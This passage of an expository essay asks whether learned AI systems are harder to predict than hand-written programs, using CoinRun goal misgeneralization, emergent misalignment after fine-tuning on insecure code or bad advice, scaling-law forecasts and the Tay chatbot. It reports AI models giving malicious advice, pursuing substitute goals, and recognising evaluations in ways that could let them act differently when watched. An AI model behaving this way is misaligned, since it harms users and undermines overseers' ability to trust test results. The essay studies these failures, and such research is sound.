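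Anyone who knew that a male beetle approaches large, brown, dimpled objects could have predicted the mistake by looking at the bottle. The trigger also suggests a remedy. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, recommend changing the bottles' colour and texture, and KUNC reports that the beetles lost interest after the manufacturers switched to smooth glass.

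Biologists call such mistakes evolutionary traps. *Rapid environmental change in games* hypothesises that an animal's behaviour after a sudden change depends on how it evolved to respond to cues in its ancestral surroundings. If so, people could in principle predict traps, but they would need to know the cues. According to *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (2016), the mechanisms behind traps remain poorly understood. Gwynne and Rentz explained the beetles' behaviour after seeing it, which is easier than predicting it.

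To predict what an animal that learns will do, an observer also needs to know what has happened to it. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) describes gannets that learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish. The fish is poor food for their chicks, but the birds keep following because they keep getting fed. Someone who knew only the gannet's built-in responses might have predicted that it would eat the fish, but not that it would change its route to follow boats. The paper also discusses animals that can learn but don't learn to escape a trap, such as a frog that lays eggs in a pond, leaves, and may never find out that the pond dried up.

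The most famous example of rigid insect behaviour is less convincing than the beetle example. A digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the popular version, she will repeat this forever, and once did so forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story widely known as an illustration of mindless, mechanical behaviour.

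Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did report the forty repetitions in 1879. But Fabre also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Later researchers got mixed results as well:

- George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on several days. She dragged her prey in after four displacements on each of two days, and after seven on the last.
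- Gerard Baerends, working with another species, could get up to twenty repetitions before a wasp changed her behaviour.
- Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from a related species.
- Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps with prey in 15 different positions. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

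The popular story would have correctly predicted the behaviour of only 12 of Brockmann's 31 wasps. It isn't clear that the others had learned anything. The Peckhams' wasp, for example, needed more displacements on the last day than on the first. Wasps may also have a good reason to repeat the visit. Brockmann thought that prey could easily get stuck if a wasp pulled it in backwards, and Teschner found that some wasps use the visit to turn around. Keijzer concludes that the story is misleadingly one-sided.

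A fixed response can make a failure easy to predict once people know the trigger, as with the beetles. But people can also overestimate how fixed a response is, as the wasps show. Argument B's comparison with built-in skills is therefore fairest when somebody knows the built-in rule, as the author of a program usually does.

### Systems that change after release

Under B4, a system may also go on learning after release. Matthias discusses a system of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. If there is a week-long conference on floor 34, the system should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and change back when the conference ends. To learn this, it has to try things, and some of them will be mistakes. Matthias imagines an executive who misses an important meeting after waiting half an hour for a lift. The manufacturer tested the system before it had learned anything from the executive's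 building.

Microsoft had a more public failure with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from conversations. Users worked together to get it to post racist and otherwise offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company said it had tested Tay under many conditions and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this attack. Microsoft had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China for more than a year without a comparable scandal.

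Tay is a weaker example of learning than people often suppose. Some of its worst messages were replies to users who told it to repeat what they said. A program that couldn't learn could have done that, and anyone who knew about the feature could have predicted it. Microsoft did not publish enough detail to show how much of the remaining behaviour came from learning. The case does show that testing can miss what determined users will do.

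Laws and regulators treat learning after release as a separate issue. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and explains adaptiveness as an ability to learn and change during use. The word "may" means that a system with frozen weights can still count as AI. If a high-risk system continues to learn, its provider can describe the expected changes at the first assessment, and changes within that description do not require a new one.

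The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach to medical software. In a 2019 discussion paper, it distinguished "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change with use. The algorithms it had allowed onto the market until then were typically locked. Congress later let manufacturers ask for advance approval of planned changes. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks and benefits. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

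These rules suggest the main objection to B4, which is that continued learning is optional. A developer can freeze the weights, delete saved notes, or test each new version before releasing it. B4 then gives a reason to limit learning after release, but not to think that every learned system is unpredictable. However, these limits can prevent useful adaptation, and a lift system that can't adapt will keep sending lifts to the wrong floors during the conference.

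The word "locked" is also less clear for a language model whose harness saves notes. If the notes count as part of the input, the model might meet the FDA's definition. But a user who asks the same question in January and June may get different answers because of what the harness saved in between.

Matthias's own concern was responsibility. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control and that nobody can control what they can't predict, so learning machines leave a gap in which nobody is responsible for harm they cause. Marino and Tamburrini accept that manufacturers may be unable to predict exactly what a learning robot will do, but deny that this leaves a gap in the law. Parents and pet owners sometimes have to answer for damage they did not foresee or directly cause, and manufacturers may have to pay for damage because they profit from the product.

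European product law has moved in this direction. Lerch describes a 2022 proposal that would have courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it was defective. The directive the EU adopted in 2024 kept this provision. A law like this can settle who pays for harm from unexpected behaviour without making that behaviour easier to predict.

### Why a good learner might be easier to predict

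One can also argue that learning makes behaviour easier to predict. Learning moves a system towards whatever works best for its goal in its environment. If only one way of behaving works well, good learners should end up behaving that way even if they started differently and have very different weights. An observer who knows the goal and the environment can work out the best behaviour without knowing how the system works inside. Hand-written rules, by contrast, contain whatever their authors put in, including mistakes, and don't improve when those mistakes cause trouble.

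Matthias's lifts are a good example. To predict that idle lifts will wait at floor 34 during the conference, one needs to know only that the system learns to reduce waiting times and that many people are using that floor. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may be able to prove that such a system will eventually reach the best average performance. He also accepts that one can make statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, but says that these don't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. The lack of a guarantee matters to the executive on floor 34, but the building's manager may need only a statistical prediction.

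A large collection of written rules can be harder to predict than this. With 1,000 rules, there are

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs that might interact. One rule may tell idle lifts to return to the ground floor while another tells them to spread out, and an observer has to find out which takes priority. If the authors have left and nobody kept good notes, the observer may learn more from watching the lifts than from reading the rules. A short, well-documented set of rules is different. If the only rule is that idle lifts return to the ground floor, anybody who reads it will know exactly where they will wait, including during a conference that the author never imagined.

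Different methods can also lead to the same answers. The early Claude model that added 36 and 59 did not use the method taught in schools, but an observer who assumed only that it could add correctly would still have predicted 95. For tasks with one right answer, B2 is often harmless, because an observer can predict what a reliable system will answer without knowing how it works.

However, the argument works only if the observer knows what the system is really learning to achieve. The reward may not show this fully, as DeepSeek's developers found when R1-Zero began to mix languages. The argument also requires one best way to behave, or at least several very similar ones. Suppose two groups of robots learn separately how to pass other members of their group in corridors. Keeping left works as well as keeping right, as long as all the robots in a group do the same. An observer can predict that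 each group will settle on a side, but would have to know the group's history to predict which.

The system must also have had time to learn in the setting where an observer wants to predict its behaviour, which is the main difficulty for new settings. In the medical example's original environment, an observer who knows the goal and the recovery rates can calculate that the system will choose injections. Bellot and colleagues accept this kind of prediction. This kind of prediction fails for the first patients who take the second drug, because neither the system nor the observer has data on how most of them will respond.

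If the system can go on learning, its choices may become predictable again. Suppose patients on the second drug recover more often with tablets. A system that tries both treatments and records the results should eventually choose tablets, and a doctor who has run a separate trial can predict this without examining the system. A system with frozen weights and no saved notes might go on choosing injections for every new patient. Continued learning can therefore make the early choices harder to predict and the later ones easier. How useful this is depends on how much harm the mistakes do in the meantime. A lift that sends a few people to the wrong floor while it learns does little harm, but a medical system might have to give some patients the worse treatment to find out which one is better.

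## How well trained models have been predicted

Argument B is about how hard it is to predict what a learned system will do in a new setting. Researchers have made and checked many predictions about real models, with mixed results. Some teams have forecast the outcome of very expensive training runs to within a fraction of a percent. In other cases, a small change in training or in the environment had effects that nobody seems to have expected.

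### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it, rewarding them only for collecting the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

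"Go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in all the training levels, so testing on more levels of that kind could not have shown which one the agent had learned. This is a small example of premise B2. In the new setting the agent kept its skills, without which it would have died or got stuck, but used them for something other than what its designers had rewarded. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization.

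A test score can hide the problem, because any agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin's position varied, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming to move right or to reach the end wall. They made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been during training. So the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

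Somebody who noticed that the coin never moved could have listed the main possibilities in advance. Langosco and colleagues also expected that agents would generally tend to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one, but it is hard to know beforehand which goal is easier. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, although its rewards had not favoured colour over shape.

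The CoinRun failure is easy to prevent once people know about it. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even a slight variation can be enough, since agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. But the designers have to know what to vary. The coin's position is an obvious candidate, whereas the text used to train a language model has too many regularities for anyone to check one by one.

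### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A version of the work later appeared in *Nature*.

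Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They then trained models on wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and got the same result in all eight. For example, when asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice in the same subjects did not behave like this. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

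Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the model already had some representation of general bad behaviour that training could easily strengthen. They call the effect surprising because people would describe the training and the result in very different terms, such as "writing insecure code" and "being evil".

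The size of the effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) asked models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data 168 questions from other subjects, eight times each, and 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. *Position* (2026), a critique, fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences and still classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned. An earlier experiment with deliberately bad code had found only 4%. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused the behaviour, and rates around 30% are much stronger evidence, although these papers used different models and questions.

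### From explaining the effect to predicting it

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters that a model learns to imitate when it first trains on text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to give bad advice. One easy way for training to do this is to strengthen the network's representation of the sort of character who gives bad advice, and such a character may also recommend robbing banks.

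To test this, they used a second network to break down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and looked for the ones that became more active after fine-tuning. The most important was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Increasing it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models removed most of the malice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar with four openly available models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with such features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

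The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the models scored zero on the misalignment test, but the feature was already clearly more active. The test showed a problem only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This is a success for prediction, though the researchers already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and they admit that an unknown kind would be harder to catch.

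Other work tries to predict the outcome before any fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity as it reads a test question can help predict how well aligned its answer will be after narrow training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for estimating how training on a dataset will change a model. In one test, the method correctly predicted that an unintended behaviour would increase, but it predicted a rate of 23.2% and the rate after training was 63.4%. Simpler checks on the wording and meaning of the data had predicted no change.

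The most exact result so far is from November 2026. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, using many different training settings. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects, a single straight line roughly fitted all five models once the researchers had converted the rates:

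Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject).

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, for instance, the formula would give these rates:

| Unsafe on medical questions | Unsafe on repair questions |
|---|---|
| 16% | 16% |
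| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% |
| 98% | 69% |

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for excessive flattery, another behaviour they studied. Some models fit the line poorly. For one pair of subjects, four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66, while the fifth had a slope of 0.16.

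Drawing such a line, however, requires test results from a few models on the second subject. A developer who had never thought to ask a coding model about money or politics would have had no points to plot. The line therefore predicts how far a known effect will spread, but it could not have revealed in 2024 that the effect existed.

### Forecasting the loss

Researchers have had much more success in predicting the training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. If engineers train larger and larger models by the same recipe, the loss falls smoothly, and a formula called a scaling law describes the curve. A simple version is

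loss = E + A / Cᵇ,

where C is the amount of computation and E is a level that no amount of computation will get below. The engineers work out E, A and *b* from small runs. Suppose the part of the loss above E is 1.00 for a small run, 0.80 with ten times the computation and 0.64 with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase removes a fifth, so the forecast for a thousand times the computation is 0.51.

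Marin, an open project that trains language models, recorded a forecast of this kind in advance for its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion weights. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, and the runs it was based on used 1/300 as much computation as the large run.

*Meta Models* (2026) checked the team's forecasts against seven large Delphi runs and found an average error of 0.018. Since the loss is −log *p*, an error of that size means the forecast of the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word was off by less than 2%. The paper's own forecasting method halved the average error to 0.009, but even this method was less accurate for much larger runs. Its error was about 0.005 for runs with three times the computation of the largest run it had learned from, and 0.032 for the run with 333 times as much.

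This success fits the idea that a good learner can be easier to predict than its inner workings suggest. Training lowers the loss, which is an exactly defined measure, and engineers can predict it without knowing what any of the 25 billion weights does. But the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so two models with the same loss might respond quite differently to a particular request.

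### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Developers and safety researchers usually care more about what a model will be able to do than about its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. The set-up also mattered. Scores on one set of common-sense questions followed no clear trend in one study but rose steadily in another that presented the questions differently.

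Researchers have argued for years about tasks on which performance stays low and then rises sharply, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both sides. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues pointed to abilities that were absent in small models and seemed to appear abruptly once models passed a certain size. The following year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abruptness might come from how people scored the answers.

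For example, suppose an answer has ten words and is scored as correct only if all ten are right. If *p* is the chance of getting each word right, the chance of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance for each word | Chance for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

As the model's chance of getting each word right rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the model improves a lot but its score hardly moves. Above 0.80, the score rises steeply. Anyone who had measured the chance for each word could have predicted the improvement.

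Scoring is only part of the explanation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. The models trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models adding well and others failing. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error.

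The share of runs that succeeded changed gradually as models got larger. For example, if a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success rises from 30% at one size to 60% at the next, the average score rises from about 31% to 56%. But somebody who trains one model at each size may well see a jump from 5% to 90%, or no change. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, because a single model can suddenly have an ability that the previous one lacked even though the odds of getting that ability change smoothly.

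Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked small language models of five sizes during training, with ten differently initialised copies of each size. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The copies that learned to do this did so abruptly and at different times, and some of the smaller copies never learned. All ten copies at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models learned sooner on average.

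The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task. This explains the jump but doesn't let anyone predict when it will come. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million weights. If large models behave the same way, a company that can afford only one large run could at best know the odds that it will produce a given ability.

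### Getting a signal from models that score zero

Even a smooth trend is no use to a forecaster if all the small models score zero. In November 2026 van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with this by making the test easier. They gave the models part of a worked solution, or combined their predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. Leaving out some adjustments for very low and very high scores, their formula is

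accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here H is the amount of help and C is the number of zeros in the amount of computation, so C = 20 means 10²⁰ operations. Suppose β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −46. Without help (H = 0), models with C = 19 and C = 20 both score well under 1%, and a forecaster can't learn much from them. With full help (H = 1), they score 12% and 50%, and the forecaster can use this difference to estimate the effect of extra computation. The forecaster can then set H to 0 and calculate that a model with C = 23 will score 50% without help.

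On a set of school mathematics problems, the largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. A hinted law based on models with at most a thousandth of its computation came within 3 percentage points, while an ordinary scaling law based on the same models was off by 13. Across several families of models and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The large models already existed, so the method could have been adjusted to fit their results, which made this an easier test than Marin's advance forecast.

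Without hints, the useful range is shorter. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that its forecasts of success rates became reliable only when they included models with at least about 1/300 to 1/100 of the large model's computation. All of these methods also forecast results on an existing test, so they can't predict an ability that nobody has thought of measuring, which is the problem that premise B3 describes.

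### Predicting single questions

An average score is little help in predicting whether a model will get a particular question right. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that number doesn't show which problems it would fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual questions.

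Researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question requires, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or an understanding of what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and also rated how hard it would be to guess each answer. They then ran 15 models on the questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to predict from the ratings alone whether the model would succeed. If a model is weak at logic and a question requires a lot of it, the program should predict failure even if the question comes from an unfamiliar test.

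They measured the predictions by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose the program gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two questions the model got right, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two it got wrong. The success has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.

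The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from the program's training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. The probabilities were also fairly accurate as percentages, with an average error of about two points on withheld tasks and four on withheld benchmarks. A language model that the researchers fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on withheld ones, at 0.79, and its accuracy fell sharply on withheld benchmarks.

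This is good evidence that learned systems can sometimes be predicted in new settings. The program used readable ratings to predict failures almost as well on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones, without access to the weights. On new benchmarks, however, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models trained to reason at length, which include the strongest current models, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues think it fell mainly because their questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few very hard problems. The method also predicts only whether an answer will be right, so it would not have predicted that a model trained on bad car advice would recommend robbing a bank.

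### How people guess

Most users have no such program and judge from what they have seen a model do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of such judgments across 79 tasks. Participants saw what a model got right or wrong and judged where else it would succeed. Their judgments were consistent enough for a computer to predict, but the models did not always succeed and fail where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

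A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. People distrust a weak model and give it only 20 easy questions. It gets 19 right and scores 19 − 9 = 10. A stronger model impresses them, so they give it 100 questions. It gets 85 right and scores 85 − 135 = −50. The stronger model is better at answering questions, but it scores lower because people overestimate it by more.

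People expect anyone who can do university mathematics to be able to add, but Zhou and colleagues point out that language models have sometimes managed university mathematics and failed at addition. Experts misjudge models too. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than models. Models' estimates of their own abilities can be wrong too. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from three companies estimated their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated how many it would solve.

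### Looking inside to predict behaviour

The theorem about the two medical treatments limits what an observer can predict from behaviour alone. An observer who can also look inside the network may do better. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using models whose behaviour during training did not reveal what they had learned.

They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string fitted two different rules equally well:

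- Equal count. Accept the string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting. Accept it only if, in addition, no closing bracket comes before the opening bracket it belongs to.

The counting rule and the nesting rule both accept `(())` and reject `(()`. They disagree about `)(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an impossible order. The researchers kept all such strings out of the training data. Every network classified at least 99% of strings like those in training correctly. On the new kind, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small third group checked only whether the first bracket was an opening one. That rule would have failed on many of the training strings, and these networks used it only on the new ones.

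Li and colleagues then looked at the networks' attention on familiar strings. In some networks, part of the attention mechanism picked out the places where there had been more closing brackets than opening ones so far. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the researchers could use a network's attention on familiar strings to predict how it would behave on new ones.

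They also disabled those parts of the attention mechanism and found that some had been working against the nesting rule. This may not matter for prediction, since a barometer helps to predict rain without causing it, but a sign that isn't a cause could stop working in a network trained differently. The experiment is a proof of concept that used very small networks and two rules the researchers already knew. With a large language model, they would first have to work out what the possible rules were.

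### Models that suspect a test

During 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which deployed agents took actions nobody had foreseen. Testing may fail to predict such actions partly because a capable model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

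If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about ordinary use. Suppose that a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent test runs. If the tests resemble ordinary use, its developers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. From those 40 runs, the developers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

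This is the worst case. A model may consider that it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway, and the 96% figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour. But developers have to find out whether it does change, and they can't do so with more tests of the same kind. CoinRun was simpler because the agent had no way to work out that it was being tested, even though the test levels differed from its training levels.

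### The missing comparison

According to Argument B, learned systems are harder to predict than hand-written ones, but none of these experiments tested a hand-written program in the same new settings, and few studies make that comparison. The failures show that trained models can surprise people, but not that they do so more often than hand-written programs would.

For the bracket experiment, a programmer could write a checker that counts opening and closing brackets from left to right and rejects the string if the closing ones ever get ahead. Anyone who read those few lines could say what the checker would do with every possible string, including kinds its author never considered. The comparison is less clear for CoinRun. A programmer might write "go to the coin", or might notice that the coin is always at the end and write the simpler "go right". A reader could tell the two programs apart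 immediately. But either program would have to recognise enemies and obstacles from the pixels on the screen, and that code could fail in ways that are much harder to foresee.

The trained models that matter most may have no hand-written counterpart to compare them with. Nobody has written a program by hand that can answer open-ended questions as GPT-4o does, and such a program might be too large for anyone to predict its behaviour from its code. The comparison is more practical for games, driving or medical decisions, where both trained and hand-written systems exist.

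The published record is also biased. Researchers may write a paper about a model that behaves bizarrely after fine-tuning, but they usually don't write one about a model that behaves as expected. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 fine-tuned models surprise their developers, and that all 20 cases are published but only one in 50 of the others is. Readers would see about 20 surprises and 20 ordinary results, and might conclude that half of all fine-tuned models surprise their developers when the true figure is 2%. Selection can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because a company that misjudges the loss of a large training run has little reason to announce it. Researchers could help with both problems by publishing their forecasts before they know the results.

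## Where AI researchers stand

Researchers often misunderstand each other on these questions because someone who disputes Argument B may have no objection to Argument A, so the table below treats breadth and prediction separately. Most of the people in it have appeared already. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and expect its effects to take decades. Nora Belrose wrote *AI is easy to control* (2023) with Quintin Pope, the critic of the evolution analogy. An empty cell means the researcher has not addressed the question directly.

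| | Does breadth come from learning? | Does learning make a system hard to predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun | Yes, but he calls the result adaptability | Not if designers fix its objectives and limits |
| Chollet | Yes, generality is efficient learning | |
| Sutton | Yes | |
| Hanson | Partly, along with a large set of built-in tools | |
| Marcus | Partly, along with built-in structure | Yes, for today's neural networks |
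| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | |
| Belrose and Pope | | Less than people fear, and less than for a brain |

### How much to build in

Nobody in the table thinks designers could build in everything a broad system needs. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the work needed to make a computer do a new task. General-purpose computers removed the need for new hardware, and machine learning removed the need to write out the logic, so people only had to collect examples.

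Marcus and Hanson give built-in structure a larger role. Hanson suggests that human culture took off when our ancestors had collected enough hard-wired mental tools to copy one another reliably. Marcus co-wrote, with Hendrycks and others, a definition of AGI that gives learning only a small weight.

Sutton rejects his reputation for wanting nothing built in. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that it and learning "should be friends." He complains that researchers fond of existing knowledge have tended in practice to play down learning. He and Marcus therefore differ less about what a mind contains than about what researchers should work on.

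LeCun denies that people are general, but this is not a rejection of Argument A. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, though they object to his word "general" and to his use of human performance as the yardstick. They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. They doubt that one system will be the best at both protein folding and folding laundry, because a network that trains on several tasks at once can get worse at some of them as the tasks compete for the same weights.

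They argue that this is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, because a designer can focus a system on proteins without building in any facts about proteins. It is also compatible with Argument A, since a specialist may have learned its specialty too.

### Limits, inspection and prediction

LeCun thinks that a system can learn a great deal and still stay within limits set by its designers. Since 2022 he has proposed "objective-driven AI", in which a system uses a learned world model to predict where each possible plan would lead, then picks the plan that best meets its objective without breaking fixed limits called guardrails. A household robot might have the objective of fetching coffee and a guardrail against bumping into people. An observer couldn't say which route the robot would take but could expect it to avoid bumping into anyone.

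If this worked, much of the unpredictability in Argument B would be harmless. But the robot relies on a learned model's predictions to check whether it is staying within its guardrails. If the model wrongly predicts that a doorway will be empty, the robot can follow its rule about people and still hit someone. The medical system with two treatments had the same problem, because the observer knew the system's goal but not all of its beliefs.

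LeCun has much less confidence in language models. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the errors of models that produce text one fragment at a time grow exponentially with length, and cite a talk in which LeCun gave a formula. If each fragment has a chance *e* of sending the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* fragments is still right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.001, the formula gives a 37% chance of still being right after 1,000 fragments and about 0.005% after 10,000. But it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to recheck its own steps. A model that repaired 99 of every 100 mistakes would still be right about 90% of the time after 10,000 fragments. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have finished the ARC-AGI-3 games if its errors had accumulated uncorrected.

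Belrose and Pope defend trained networks on other grounds, arguing that AI should be easier to shape than people are. Developers can read every weight and internal signal of a network, change any of them, and run copies through as many tests as they like, and nobody can do this to a human brain. Training also adjusts the whole network directly towards the behaviour developers reward, while parents and teachers can only influence a child from outside.

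Researchers can read a network's weights without understanding them. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, call the structure that networks learn mostly incomprehensible and conclude that AI is unreliable beyond its statistical guarantees. The evidence so far lies between these views. OpenAI's researchers could turn down GPT-4o's "toxic persona", which would be impossible in a person, but they found it only after seeing the misbehaviour.

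Belrose and Pope also compare networks with brains, whereas the comparison in Argument B is with programs whose skills people wrote. Both sides could be right, because a network could be easier to predict than a person but harder to predict than a page of code.

Marcus accepts the comparison with written programs. In a 2018 critique of deep learning, he complained that neural networks are opaque, hard to engineer with and not fully trustworthy. He proposes combining them with explicit rules and symbols, which would restore some of what is missing according to B1. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to rely less on prediction. They recommend ordinary safeguards, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which can limit the damage from behaviour that nobody foresaw.

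### Four complaints about language models

In 2025 four well-known people argued that language models lack something that human learners have, although they did not all mean the same thing.

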